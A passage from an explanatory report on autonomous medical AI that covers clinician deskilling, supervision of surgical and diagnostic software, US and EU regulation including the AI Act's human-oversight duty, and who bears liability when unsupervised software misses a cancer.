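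Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The patients also differed between the two periods. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which makes the result more striking, because doctors find more adenomas in men and the detection rate should have risen. However, the number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

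A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of working with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
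|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The trial was too small to rule out a fall of up to about five percentage points in their detection rate.

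Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that some loss of skill is acceptable if doctors use the attention they save for other parts of the examination, but dangerous if they can no longer cope when the software fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate measurements of doctors' performance with and without it. In their reply, the Polish researchers call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for better trials.

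### Supervising a robot that is already moving

A radiologist who doubts a result can enlarge the image, look up an old scan or ask a colleague without the delay harming the patient. A surgeon supervising a robot has to recognize a mistake and stop the robot before it does damage. If an instrument moves at 20 mm a second and the surgeon takes half a second to react, the instrument will travel 10 mm before it stops, which could be far enough to cut an artery.

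A surgeon's attention therefore can't replace automatic limits on the robot's movement. The Seoul appendix robot had limits that would have stopped it if its instruments had strayed too far. The surgeon is better suited to judging things that change more slowly, such as whether the robot is working on the right structure.

Engineers can also make the robot wait for approval, as STAR did before each stitch in live pigs. This gave the operator time to check each stitch's position, but it slowed the operation. A robot can't always wait, though. If it has just cut a blood vessel, the patient will keep bleeding while it waits for instructions.

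Taking over from a robot is harder than stopping it. The surgeon has to know what the robot has already cut or clipped, where its instruments are and what it was about to do. They may also need to move from a screen to the operating table, or change instruments, before they can act. The surgeon who took over from the Seoul robot did so at an easy moment, before the robot had moved and when nothing was wrong inside the animal. A robot is more likely to need help when the anatomy is unusual or bleeding hides the view, and these conditions also make the operation harder for a surgeon.

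The supervising surgeon also needs practice. A robot might clip the duct and artery by itself in gallbladder operations and hand control to the surgeon in one operation out of 50. A surgeon who does 200 of these operations a year would then do this step by hand only four times, each time in a difficult case. The next generation of surgeons might never learn it on easy cases. Regular operations without the robot, or practice on a simulator, would help preserve the skill but would use up some of the time the robot was meant to save.

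### Checking every case, a sample or the whole system

Hospitals can supervise a machine in three main ways, and each can easily become a formality.

| Form of supervision | Whom it can protect | What makes it effective |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every case | The current patient | A skilled doctor with enough time, who forms their own opinion and is free to disagree |
| Checking a sample | Patients in the sample, and future patients | Random selection, enough cases, and a way to call patients back |
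| Supervising the whole system | Mainly future patients | Data on what happened to patients, limits set in advance, and someone with the power to switch the machine off |

A hospital that has a doctor check every case needs to know whether the checks improve decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the doctor's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting the changes in both directions. A hospital could also occasionally include an image with a known cancer that the software has missed. If the doctor regularly signs off such images as normal, the check is not protecting patients from the software's errors.

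Berger and colleagues tested a way to keep the doctor's opinion independent. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. But it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and that person accepted the AI's wrong answers more often than someone who had received its advice. The method works best when the AI is usually right and the people are good at the task on their own.

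The sample check costs less, but it does not help patients outside the sample. The sample also has to be large, often thousands of chest X-rays, to detect even a doubling of the error rate. Reviewers should not know what the software decided, since seeing "normal" may make them look less carefully. If they could tell that the software had cleared every image in the sample, the hospital would need to mix in some that it had not cleared.

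Supervising a system across all its patients can reveal problems that doctors miss when they check one patient at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Sánchez, a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the program had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor on the ward would have seen many false alarms but could not have worked out how many cases the program was missing.

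This kind of supervision also depends on having people who can take over. If a monitoring system like Vara's turned off autonomous reporting, a site that had used the software to manage with fewer radiologists might struggle to have them read every mammogram. Its managers would have a strong reason to keep the software running while they investigated the problem.

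## What does the law allow a machine to decide alone?

In the United States and the European Union, a machine may decide alone only on narrow tasks for which its maker has received permission. Regulators authorise a product for an *intended use*, which is the maker's statement of what the product does, for which patients and with what equipment. They don't license software to practise medicine in general, as they license doctors. Other laws may still require a person to sign the result, so a hospital can be forbidden to run a certified autonomous program without human involvement.

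### Autonomy is a claim the maker has to prove

The intended use determines what evidence the maker needs. A company that sells software to help radiologists has to show that it is safe and useful when a radiologist also reads the image. To sell the same software as a replacement for the radiologist, the company has to show that the results are safe when nobody reads the image.

Vara has gone through this process in steps, needing a new certificate for each larger role. Grand Challenge's catalogue entry *Vara* lists an early intended use in which the company's mammogram software "aids in assessing" images. In October 2025, Vara received a certificate for software that acts as an independent second reader, both in screening and for women with symptoms. The September 2026 certificate lets the software report normal mammograms alone, but only in organised screening, so this role covers fewer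 women than the previous one.

An authorisation mainly restricts the uses for which a company may sell its product. American doctors can generally use a device "off-label", for a purpose or patient the FDA has not reviewed, if they judge it appropriate. Doctors may therefore use an autonomous program to examine people it was never tested on, although the company is not allowed to advertise it for them.

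### The 2018 decision on eye disease

The FDA authorised IDx-DR, the retinal software, on 11 April 2018, three months after the company applied. No similar device was on the market, so the company used the "De Novo" route, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The decision created a legal category, the retinal diagnostic software device. Later products can enter this category through a shorter route, 510(k), if their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. EyeArt did so in August 2020, according to Innolitics' *K200667*.

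*IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary from the consultancy Innolitics, shows how narrow the permission was. The FDA limited the software to one disease, to adults not already diagnosed with it, and to one camera model, the Topcon NW400. Clinics could buy it only on a physician's order. The company had to warn clinics that the software does not check for glaucoma and that patients whose photographs it can't grade may have sight-threatening disease.

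The company also had to show that the result did not depend on who took the photographs. In a separate test, operators photographed 24 people repeatedly with different cameras, producing 240 sets of images, and the software's answers agreed 99.6% of the time.

Under one of the warnings, physicians should review the software's results and advise patients about referrals, so a doctor is still involved. Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* describes IDx-DR as the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting "the image or results". Both descriptions can be right. A family doctor who passes on a negative result has not examined the retina and is unlikely to know if the software is wrong, but might still refer a patient who complains of blurred vision.

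The conditions for the whole category are now in US regulations. eCFR's *Title 21* requires every maker of such software to provide:

- clinical tests of sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under the expected conditions of use, including how much the results vary with the operator and the camera;
- a training programme for operators, and a test of whether it works;
- a protocol defining which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness;
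- warnings that the software gives only a screening diagnosis and that follow-up care is critical.

The regulation sets no minimum accuracy. The thresholds for IDx-DR were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, but the FDA can accept different figures for another product.

None of these conditions requires the maker to keep measuring accuracy after release. The protocol for changes covers the company's changes to the software, and Innolitics' *K213037* shows that a later version of IDx-DR was cleared separately in June 2022. But accuracy can also fall when clinics see different patients or take worse photographs. Tying the software to one camera removes one cause, but for the others the FDA relies largely on its general rules for reporting malfunctions and injuries. Those rules are a weak safeguard when a patient has no reason to suspect a mistake.

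### Why software that reads images still needs permission

American hospitals also use medical software that the FDA has never reviewed. In 2016, Congress decided that some software for health professionals is not a medical device at all. To qualify, it has to meet four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in a guidance document issued in January:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory test or sensor.
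2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to them.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that analyses retinal photographs, X-rays or mammograms fails the first criterion, whether or not a doctor checks its answers. The FDA cannot exempt it through guidance, because the criterion is in the statute. Autonomous software would also fail the fourth criterion, because no professional reviews the basis for its answer before the patient receives it.

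The guidance did relax the FDA's treatment of programs that give a doctor a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency used to regulate these programs, but it now does not intend to enforce the device rules against them if only one option is clinically appropriate and they meet the other criteria. The examples in the table come from Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the corrected version of 29 January.

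| The FDA does not intend to regulate software that | It still regulates software that |
|---|---|
| predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | predicts such a problem in the next 24 hours |
| drafts a summary and a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | analyses the image to produce the findings |
| estimates the risk of death in the 90 days after a lung transplant, to help with planning | predicts death in hospital from near-real-time measurements, to trigger urgent care |

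Two of the regulated examples involve decisions that doctors must make quickly. The FDA reasons that automation bias gets worse under time pressure, because the doctor has no time to consider other information.

Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who expects little effect on ordinary radiology software but thinks the second example "opens the door" to many uses of language models. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the guidance is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. This seems right for machines that act alone. The greater risk comes from software that officially only assists a doctor. If a busy doctor accepts its single recommendation every time, the software is close to making the decision,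 and the FDA may never have examined how often it is wrong.

### European certificates and a duty that starts in 2028

In the European Union, the maker of a medium- or high-risk device needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products. The maker can then put a CE mark on the device and sell it in every member state. Vara's mammogram software is in Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk.

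The EU makes less information public than the US does. The FDA published its reasons for authorising IDx-DR, along with the evidence. EU law requires a public summary of clinical evidence for implants and for devices in Class III, the highest-risk class, but not for Class IIb software. A screening programme that wants to know why a notified body thought it safe to leave mammograms unread by a human may have to ask the company.

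The EU's 2024 AI Act adds a second set of duties for "high-risk" systems. According to MDCG (2025), a group of national device regulators, an AI medical device is high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment, as all those in Classes IIa, IIb and III do. Software that only assists a radiologist can therefore fall into the same high-risk category as software that works alone. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements along with those of device law, so the maker does not need two separate assessments.

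One of these requirements, in Article 14, is human oversight. It was due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Vara's press release correctly says the Act "will require" oversight, but the company's chief executive, in a post the same day, treated the duty as already in force, as The Next Web noticed.

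Even after the duty takes effect, a company that has already lawfully sold one copy of a system can go on selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to it. (The 2024 Act sets a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which might include some screening programmes.) Most medical software changes often, so this exemption may not last long. But it gives companies a reason to put off a major improvement to an older product, even one that would make it safer.

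The duty could also shrink. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where medical device law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and it may then limit the Act's requirements for those devices, including Article 14. Device makers wanted the AI requirements moved entirely into device law. MedTech Europe, their trade association, reports that the European Parliament supported this but national governments insisted that both laws apply. The argument continues in a planned revision of device law, which the Commission wants to make the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

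### Can someone oversee decisions they never see?

Vara argues that the AI Act requires a human "on the loop", and that Vara's own monitoring system, ATMON, guarantees this. Nobody reads the mammograms that the software clears, but ATMON can return all reading at a site to radiologists.

The wording of Article 14 gives Vara a good case. Its main paragraphs, reproduced in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), require that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and that the oversight measures suit its risks, level of autonomy and context. A law that adjusts oversight to the level of autonomy must allow some autonomy. When software identifies someone from their face or other physical features, the article also requires at least two people to confirm the identification separately before anyone acts on it. The legislators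 could have required a person to check every mammogram, but they did not.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), an analysis of the roles people can have around an AI system, similarly concludes that an overseer, as it uses the term, can step in without taking part in every decision. It also concludes that a person who clicks "approve" each time without thinking is not really overseeing the system.

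The difficulty for Vara is the fourth paragraph of Article 14. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises it as requiring that overseers be able to know what the system can and can't do, guard against trusting it too much, read its results properly, and reject a result or shut the system down. It concludes that Article 14 requires a human who can override the system, but not one who is present. A radiologist can stop Vara's software at a whole site, but to override a wrong "normal" for a particular woman, the radiologist would first have to know that her result was wrong.

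*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this weakness in general terms. It distinguishes people on the loop from people "over the loop", who only set a system's objectives and review its overall performance. This second kind of supervision works for large numbers of cases but is slow to reveal harm to individuals. ATMON is closer to it, because it tracks a site's overall figures. ATMON is also software, whereas Article 14 requires oversight by people.

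Supervising the whole system can probably satisfy Article 14, but installing ATMON is not enough. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. At a screening site, that should mean named radiologists who re-read a sample of the cleared mammograms and can look at any of them, call a woman back or switch the software off even when ATMON has raised no alarm. A site where people only wait for ATMON's warnings would have a much weaker case, because missed cancers at a typical site are too rare for the monthly figures to show a gradual increase. The September certificate doesn't settle the question, because the duty was not yet in force when Vara received it.

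### Laws that can forbid a certified machine

In Britain, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations require a human operator to sign the report of every X-ray, so autonomous reporting is illegal there even if the software is certified. Nash and colleagues add that the regulations define a report as a clinical evaluation, which covers what the finding means for the patient as well as the finding itself. Software that analyses only the image might not meet that definition even if the law no longer required a signature. Nash and colleagues want radiologists, regulators, companies and patients to agree on safety thresholds first and then amend the rules.

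These regulations apply because an X-ray exposes the patient to radiation, not because the decision is especially dangerous. They don't cover a photograph of the retina, which uses no ionising radiation, even though a missed diagnosis can lead to blindness. A rule based on the consequences of an error would treat the two tests more alike.

Radiation law in the EU is less explicit. A 2013 directive makes a practitioner clinically responsible for every medical exposure, including the clinical evaluation of its outcome, but does not state that the practitioner must look at each image. That may explain why a clinic in Lithuania has let software report normal chest X-rays, while the hospital in Leiden, under the same directive, believes that a physician has to validate each one. National laws and regulators fill in the details, so a CE mark valid in both countries does not allow the same practice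 in both.

In breast screening, national guidelines also determine whether a programme may depart from the usual two readers. Vara acknowledges that some guidelines do not yet permit autonomous triage, although a guideline may be easier to change than a statute.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. An organisation that uses health data to make such a decision generally needs the person's explicit consent or a basis in a law that serves a substantial public interest.

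Nash and colleagues describe Article 22 as a right to opt out, and conclude that hospitals would need to let patients refuse autonomous reporting. EU law is stricter than this description suggests. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and applies even if nobody objects. In Britain, Parliament replaced Article 22 in 2025 and loosened the limits on many automated decisions, but kept tighter conditions for those that use health data.

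It is less clear when a medical result counts as a decision. If software reports a chest X-ray as normal, the doctor who requested it still decides what to do next, so the hospital could argue that the process is not solely automated. This argument is weaker in breast screening, because when software clears a woman's mammogram, no doctor considers her case and she waits for her next invitation.

A signature would not necessarily solve the problem either. In the credit case, the court decided that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of vague promises of human oversight, points out that the UK's data regulator also expects human input to be "meaningful". A hospital whose radiologists signed hundreds of automatic reports without opening the images might formally satisfy the radiation rules but still be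 making automated decisions under data-protection law.

### Japan and China keep the doctor in charge

Japanese law reserves the practice of medicine for doctors, and in 2018 the health ministry advised that AI programs only support diagnosis and treatment, with the doctor responsible for the final decision. This allows very capable software, but it would be hard to reconcile with letting software report on X-rays that no doctor has seen.

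China's rules on online care are more explicit. Issued in 2022, they forbid AI software to replace doctors in treating patients over the internet or to generate prescriptions automatically. The rules cover only online care, not every medical device, and they predate the newest systems. They contrast with two recent American steps, both involving medicines.

### Insulin advice and prescription renewals

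On 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a program that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The patient talks or types to a conversational agent about blood glucose, meals and symptoms, and receives instructions for the next dose. In June 2026, the company announced that it had clearance for software with a patient-facing large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and was starting to introduce the product at Cleveland Clinic and two other health systems. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* connects this announcement to the December clearance. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) expresses less certainty that the announcement and the clearance concern the same version.

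The clearance is narrow, because a health professional sets the patient's glucose targets, dosing rules and safety limits in advance, and conventional software calculates each dose from them. The FDA also approved in advance some changes the company may make later, provided they don't alter the fixed dosing logic. As with an automated insulin pump, nobody approves each dose, but a clinician has chosen the rules for calculating it. UpDoc is slower and less independent than a pump, because the patient still has to take the insulin.

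The conversation adds a new source of error. If a patient says their glucose is 115 and the program records 150, it may recommend too much insulin even if its calculation is correct. The company submitted no clinical testing for the clearance. The FDA compared UpDoc with an existing insulin-dosing program and classed it as a drug-dose calculator, under a regulation originally written for lung-function calculators. An earlier Stanford trial of a voice assistant for adjusting insulin gives the general approach some support, but it does not show how often the cleared product misunderstands people.

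In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which a program made by Doctronic could renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each renewal. State law normally reserves renewals for licensed professionals, but a state office can temporarily relax the rules for companies testing AI. The pilot initially covered about 190 common medicines and excluded pain medicines, ADHD medicines and injections. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the program could continue alone.

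That review would catch a program that often makes serious mistakes, but not one that makes them occasionally. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Renewing a medicine that a doctor has already chosen is much easier than choosing one, but a renewal can do harm if the patient's kidneys have failed or another doctor has added a drug that interacts with the medicine.

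Utah's waiver applies only to the state's own rules, so it can't authorise the program in another state or exempt a company from federal device law. FDA clearance, in turn, doesn't override state laws on who may practise medicine. McGuireWoods expects those laws and human-in-the-loop requirements to keep most clinical AI in a supporting role for now.

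## Who is responsible when an unsupervised machine causes harm?

When unsupervised software misses a cancer, perhaps nobody deserves blame for that particular mistake. But people decided how many mistakes to accept, which patients the software would examine and whether anyone would check its work, and they should answer for those decisions. The law can also make a company pay compensation without proof that anyone was careless. A new European directive makes such claims easier, but only for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

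### A cancer on an X-ray that nobody read

Suppose a family doctor sends a former smoker with a cough for a chest X-ray, in an EU country that allows autonomous reporting. The hospital's software scores the image below its threshold and reports it as normal, and no radiologist sees it. Two years later, a CT scan shows lung cancer. A radiologist looks up the old X-ray and finds a faint shadow in the same place.

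| | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | How often the software missed disease in tests | The design, the training data, the warnings and the updates |
| Hospital | The maker's figures, its own patients and equipment, and the results of any audit | Whether to use the software, for which patients, and how many cleared X-rays to re-read |
| Family doctor | The cough and the smoking, but perhaps not that software wrote the report | Whether to order a CT scan anyway |
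| Notified body, which certified the software | The evidence the maker submitted | Whether the maker could sell it, and for what use |

The maker, the hospital and the notified body all knew that the software would miss some tumours, though nobody knew that this X-ray showed one. In the British silent trial by Storey and colleagues, one in 400 of the X-rays that the software would have cleared contained a significant finding.

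In some versions of this case, it is easy to decide who is responsible. The maker is to blame if it knew that the software often overlooked tumours behind the heart and kept quiet, and the hospital is to blame if it replaced its X-ray machines and never checked whether the software still worked. It is hard to decide when everyone did their job properly and the software still missed the cancer.

### Why a learning machine might leave nobody to blame

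The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the idea that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose how to act on them. With ordinary products, this makes it clear who is responsible. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire because they knew how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

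A machine that learns makes this division harder. Its developers can't read what a neural network has learned the way they can read a list of rules, so they infer it from tests. If the machine keeps learning after its release, it may also behave in ways that nobody has tested. Matthias concludes that neither the maker nor the user then has enough control to deserve blame. Society can either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that no one will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

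One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its developers had made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, and he argues that nobody could justly blame the programmer for one. He also considers having an expert confirm each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he objects that the program is meant for places with no expert, and that nobody would need it if every machine came with one.

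This answer works for a remote clinic, but not for the hospital in our case, which has radiologists and chose not to have them read the image. Matthias's point about continued learning also applies less to a product like IDx-DR, which does not change as it examines patients. But he is right that tests can show how often a neural network fails but not which patient it will fail next.

Matthias says that knowing a machine's failure rate is not enough to make someone responsible for the harm it causes, because a statistic doesn't guarantee that the machine will work on a given occasion. That seems right about blame for a single error, but people can still be responsible for a rate they chose. Someone who lowers the software's sensitivity so that it clears more X-rays doesn't know which patients' illnesses it will miss, but has decided to let it miss more of them, and owes those patients a reason.

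### The argument from killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, uses a similar argument to conclude that some machines are wrong to use at all. He asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, and rejects each candidate:

- The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong target. Blaming them for what an autonomous machine later decides would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
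- The commanding officer accepted a risk, much as an officer does who fires artillery that may land off target. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer did not control that choice.
- The machine can't be punished, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow thinks this matters because respect for the people killed requires someone to answer for their deaths. Their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened. Accidents with nobody to blame are unavoidable in war, but he considers it unethical to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

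His conclusion is less convincing for medicine. A weapon is meant to kill, whereas the software failed to find a disease that was already there. Medicine also accepts some harm for which nobody is to blame, such as a fatal reaction to a correctly prescribed drug. The demand for an explanation still applies, however, and a hospital that tells the patient only that "the computer missed it" has not explained why it let the computer decide.

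The argument also assumes that a machine can be independent enough to excuse the people around it but not independent enough to be blamed itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, contends that this assumption is incoherent. Whether or not the argument holds for weapons, X-ray software doesn't choose its own aims in Sparrow's sense. People chose the disease it looks for, the patients it examines and the score below which it clears them. The hospital is therefore closer to the officer who fires the artillery, whom Sparrow is willing to hold responsible.

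### Taking responsibility in advance

One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that many responsibility gaps appear because nobody assigned the work beforehand. Before the hospital switches the software on, it can name who approves the threshold, who arranges for cleared X-rays to be re-read, and who must stop the software if misses increase. If the cancer was missed because the re-reading had lapsed, the person assigned to arrange it failed to do their job. This reply covers preventable failures, but not a miss that happens when everyone has done their work.

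Italy has attached criminal penalties to some of these duties. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 makes it a crime to omit required safeguards or human oversight for a high-risk AI system if the omission endangers life or safety. The decree may have little effect on hospitals at first, because the AI Act's requirements for medical devices don't apply until August 2028.

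Responsibility can also be shared. The maker's warning may have been vague, the hospital's audit too small, and the family doctor too quick to stop worrying about the cough. None of these alone explains the missed cancer, but each party can answer for their part. This weakens the assumption that no one is responsible unless someone controlled the whole outcome. The danger is that each party will blame the others. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes developers blaming the way hospitals introduce the software, hospitals blaming poor training, and clinicians blaming opaque algorithms.

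One person could agree in advance to answer for everything the machine does. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility and propose that someone of high enough standing could accept it for a military robot. In a hospital, the medical director might accept it before the software reads its first X-ray. A harmed patient would then have someone to confront, and the director would have a strong reason to reject a product backed by weak evidence.

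The director knows no more about the patient's X-ray after signing. The signature creates a duty to explain, apologise and put things right, but it doesn't make the director guilty of missing the tumour. The arrangement is fair only if the director could have refused to sign. A junior radiologist whose employer adds their name to every automatic report has not accepted responsibility in this sense.

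### When the nearest doctor gets the blame

That radiologist illustrates the opposite worry, that someone will be blamed for an error they had no real chance to prevent. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* uses the term "liability sinks" for professionals held accountable for AI decisions they have little control over. It reports that most AI companies disclaim liability, which leaves physicians liable.

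Suppose a hospital required a radiologist to sign 300 automatic reports a day without time to open the images. If a report missed a cancer, the signature would make the radiologist easy to blame. Sparrow sees the same difficulty in a fighter pilot who fires at a target software has labelled hostile. The pilot makes the final decision but relies on a judgment they can't check in time. Supervisors often miss errors even when they do look, so a fair test of responsibility is whether the person had the time, information and authority to find the mistake.

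Physicians' organisations have objected to some rules that make doctors responsible for algorithms. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association (AMA) told TechNation that some proposed rules would have placed liability for an algorithm's output solely on the physician using it. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (2024) says the association also opposed a US rule that requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discrimination by algorithms. A doctor can ask an algorithm's maker for accuracy figures by ethnic group, but a single practice usually has too few patients to check them.

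The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in shifting liability away from them. Doctors who rely on software are sometimes at fault. The family doctor in our case knew about the patient's cough and smoking, information the software didn't have. If the patient came back three months later coughing blood and the doctor still relied on the "normal" X-ray, that would be the doctor's own mistake. The doctor would have a better excuse if the hospital had never disclosed that no radiologist had seen the image.

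### What the patient would have to prove

Courts deal mainly with compensation, which doesn't always depend on blame. An injured patient could claim that someone was negligent (failed to take reasonable care) or that the software was a defective product. Either way, the patient must also show that the negligence or defect caused the harm.

| Claim | What the patient must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
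| Negligence by the family doctor | A competent doctor would have ordered more tests | The report said the X-ray was normal |
| Negligence by the hospital | It chose, installed or monitored the software carelessly | The hospital holds most of the evidence |
| Negligence by the maker | It designed or tested the software carelessly, or gave poor warnings | The maker holds most of the evidence |
| Defective product | The software was less safe than people are entitled to expect | Even good software misses some cancers |

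A missed tumour does not by itself prove negligence, because careful radiologists miss some too. When a radiologist misses one, a court can ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen it. The right comparison for software is less clear, because a program might miss a tumour that almost any radiologist would notice and still make fewer mistakes overall. If courts judged the program only by its overall error rate, this patient would have no claim. Judging it by each miss could lead courts to repeatedly fault a program that is safer than radiologists.

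Causation can be just as hard to prove. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a British doctor wrongly told a man that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the delay in treatment reduced his estimated chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. Under this rule, our patient might get nothing if the cancer was already more likely than not to be fatal when the software missed it. Some American states instead allow compensation for the lost chance itself.

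The notified body would be difficult to sue. In a 2017 case about faulty breast implants, the EU's Court of Justice held that such a body has no general duty to inspect devices, although it must act on evidence that a device may not comply with the rules. The court left it to national law to decide when patients can claim compensation from a notified body.

In the United States, a claim against the maker may depend on how the FDA authorised the device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a pacemaker cleared through the 510(k) route, but in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) it blocked most such claims for devices that had passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. A patient may therefore have fewer rights against the maker of an implanted defibrillator, which needs premarket approval, than against the maker of diagnostic software.

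None of these decisions involved autonomous AI. The lawsuits over the TruDi navigation system concern an assistive device. In 2024, the AMA expected courts to settle most questions about liability for medical AI, which it called "novel and complex".

### Europe's new rules on defective software

The EU has had no-fault product liability since 1985, but it was unclear whether the old rules covered software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computer or over the internet, and that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A hospital that develops software for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

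The patient would still have to show that the software was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety the public is entitled to expect. When a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, courts must consider whether it failed to do so. Cancer-detecting software is arguably such a product. But no test finds every cancer, and a court could decide that one miss in 400 is what the public should expect. A warning about missed cancers would not protect the maker if the software was otherwise defective.

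Several other rules would help the patient:

- If the patient shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective.
- If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The maker can still try to disprove it.
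- The maker remains liable for a defect that arises after release from an update or from machine learning under its control.
- The maker can't limit its liability to the patient through a contract, and a mistake by someone else, such as the family doctor, doesn't reduce what it owes.

The directive therefore answers the part of Matthias's argument about compensation. He argued that a maker can't justly be held responsible for behaviour it could not predict. Under the directive, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The maker has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. But a maker that has published its software's miss rate can hardly use this defence for a missed cancer, because it already knew that the software misses some.

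A maker might also argue that it supplied only information, which the directive excludes. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had given harmful advice. The maker's argument looks weak for diagnostic software, because the directive expressly covers AI systems and the software produces the report instead of printing what someone wrote.

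A 2015 ruling by the Court of Justice is more helpful to patients. It held that if a group of pacemakers or implanted defibrillators has a potential defect, a court may treat each device in the group as defective without proof that the individual device is faulty. The new directive keeps this principle. Copies of the same version of a program are identical, so proof of a fault at one hospital could help patients at many others. The principle would not help patients if the software had no fault beyond its expected error rate.

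### Which cases will the directive cover?

The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the date of the injury doesn't matter. If our hospital installed its software in 2022, the 1985 rules would generally still apply to a cancer found in 2028. But if the software were substantially modified, including by a major update, it would count as a new product and come under the new rules.

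Patients have three years to claim after they learn of the harm, the defect and who is liable. The final deadline is normally ten years after the product went on the market, but it extends to 25 years if medical evidence shows that the injury was slow to emerge, which could matter for a slow-growing cancer.

Many countries are late in adopting the directive. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published on 3 November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished, with 12 countries under way and 13 reporting no significant progress. Germany now belongs in the first group too, because it published its new law on 27 October. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson. Patients normally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company until their own country has adopted it, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it where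 they can.

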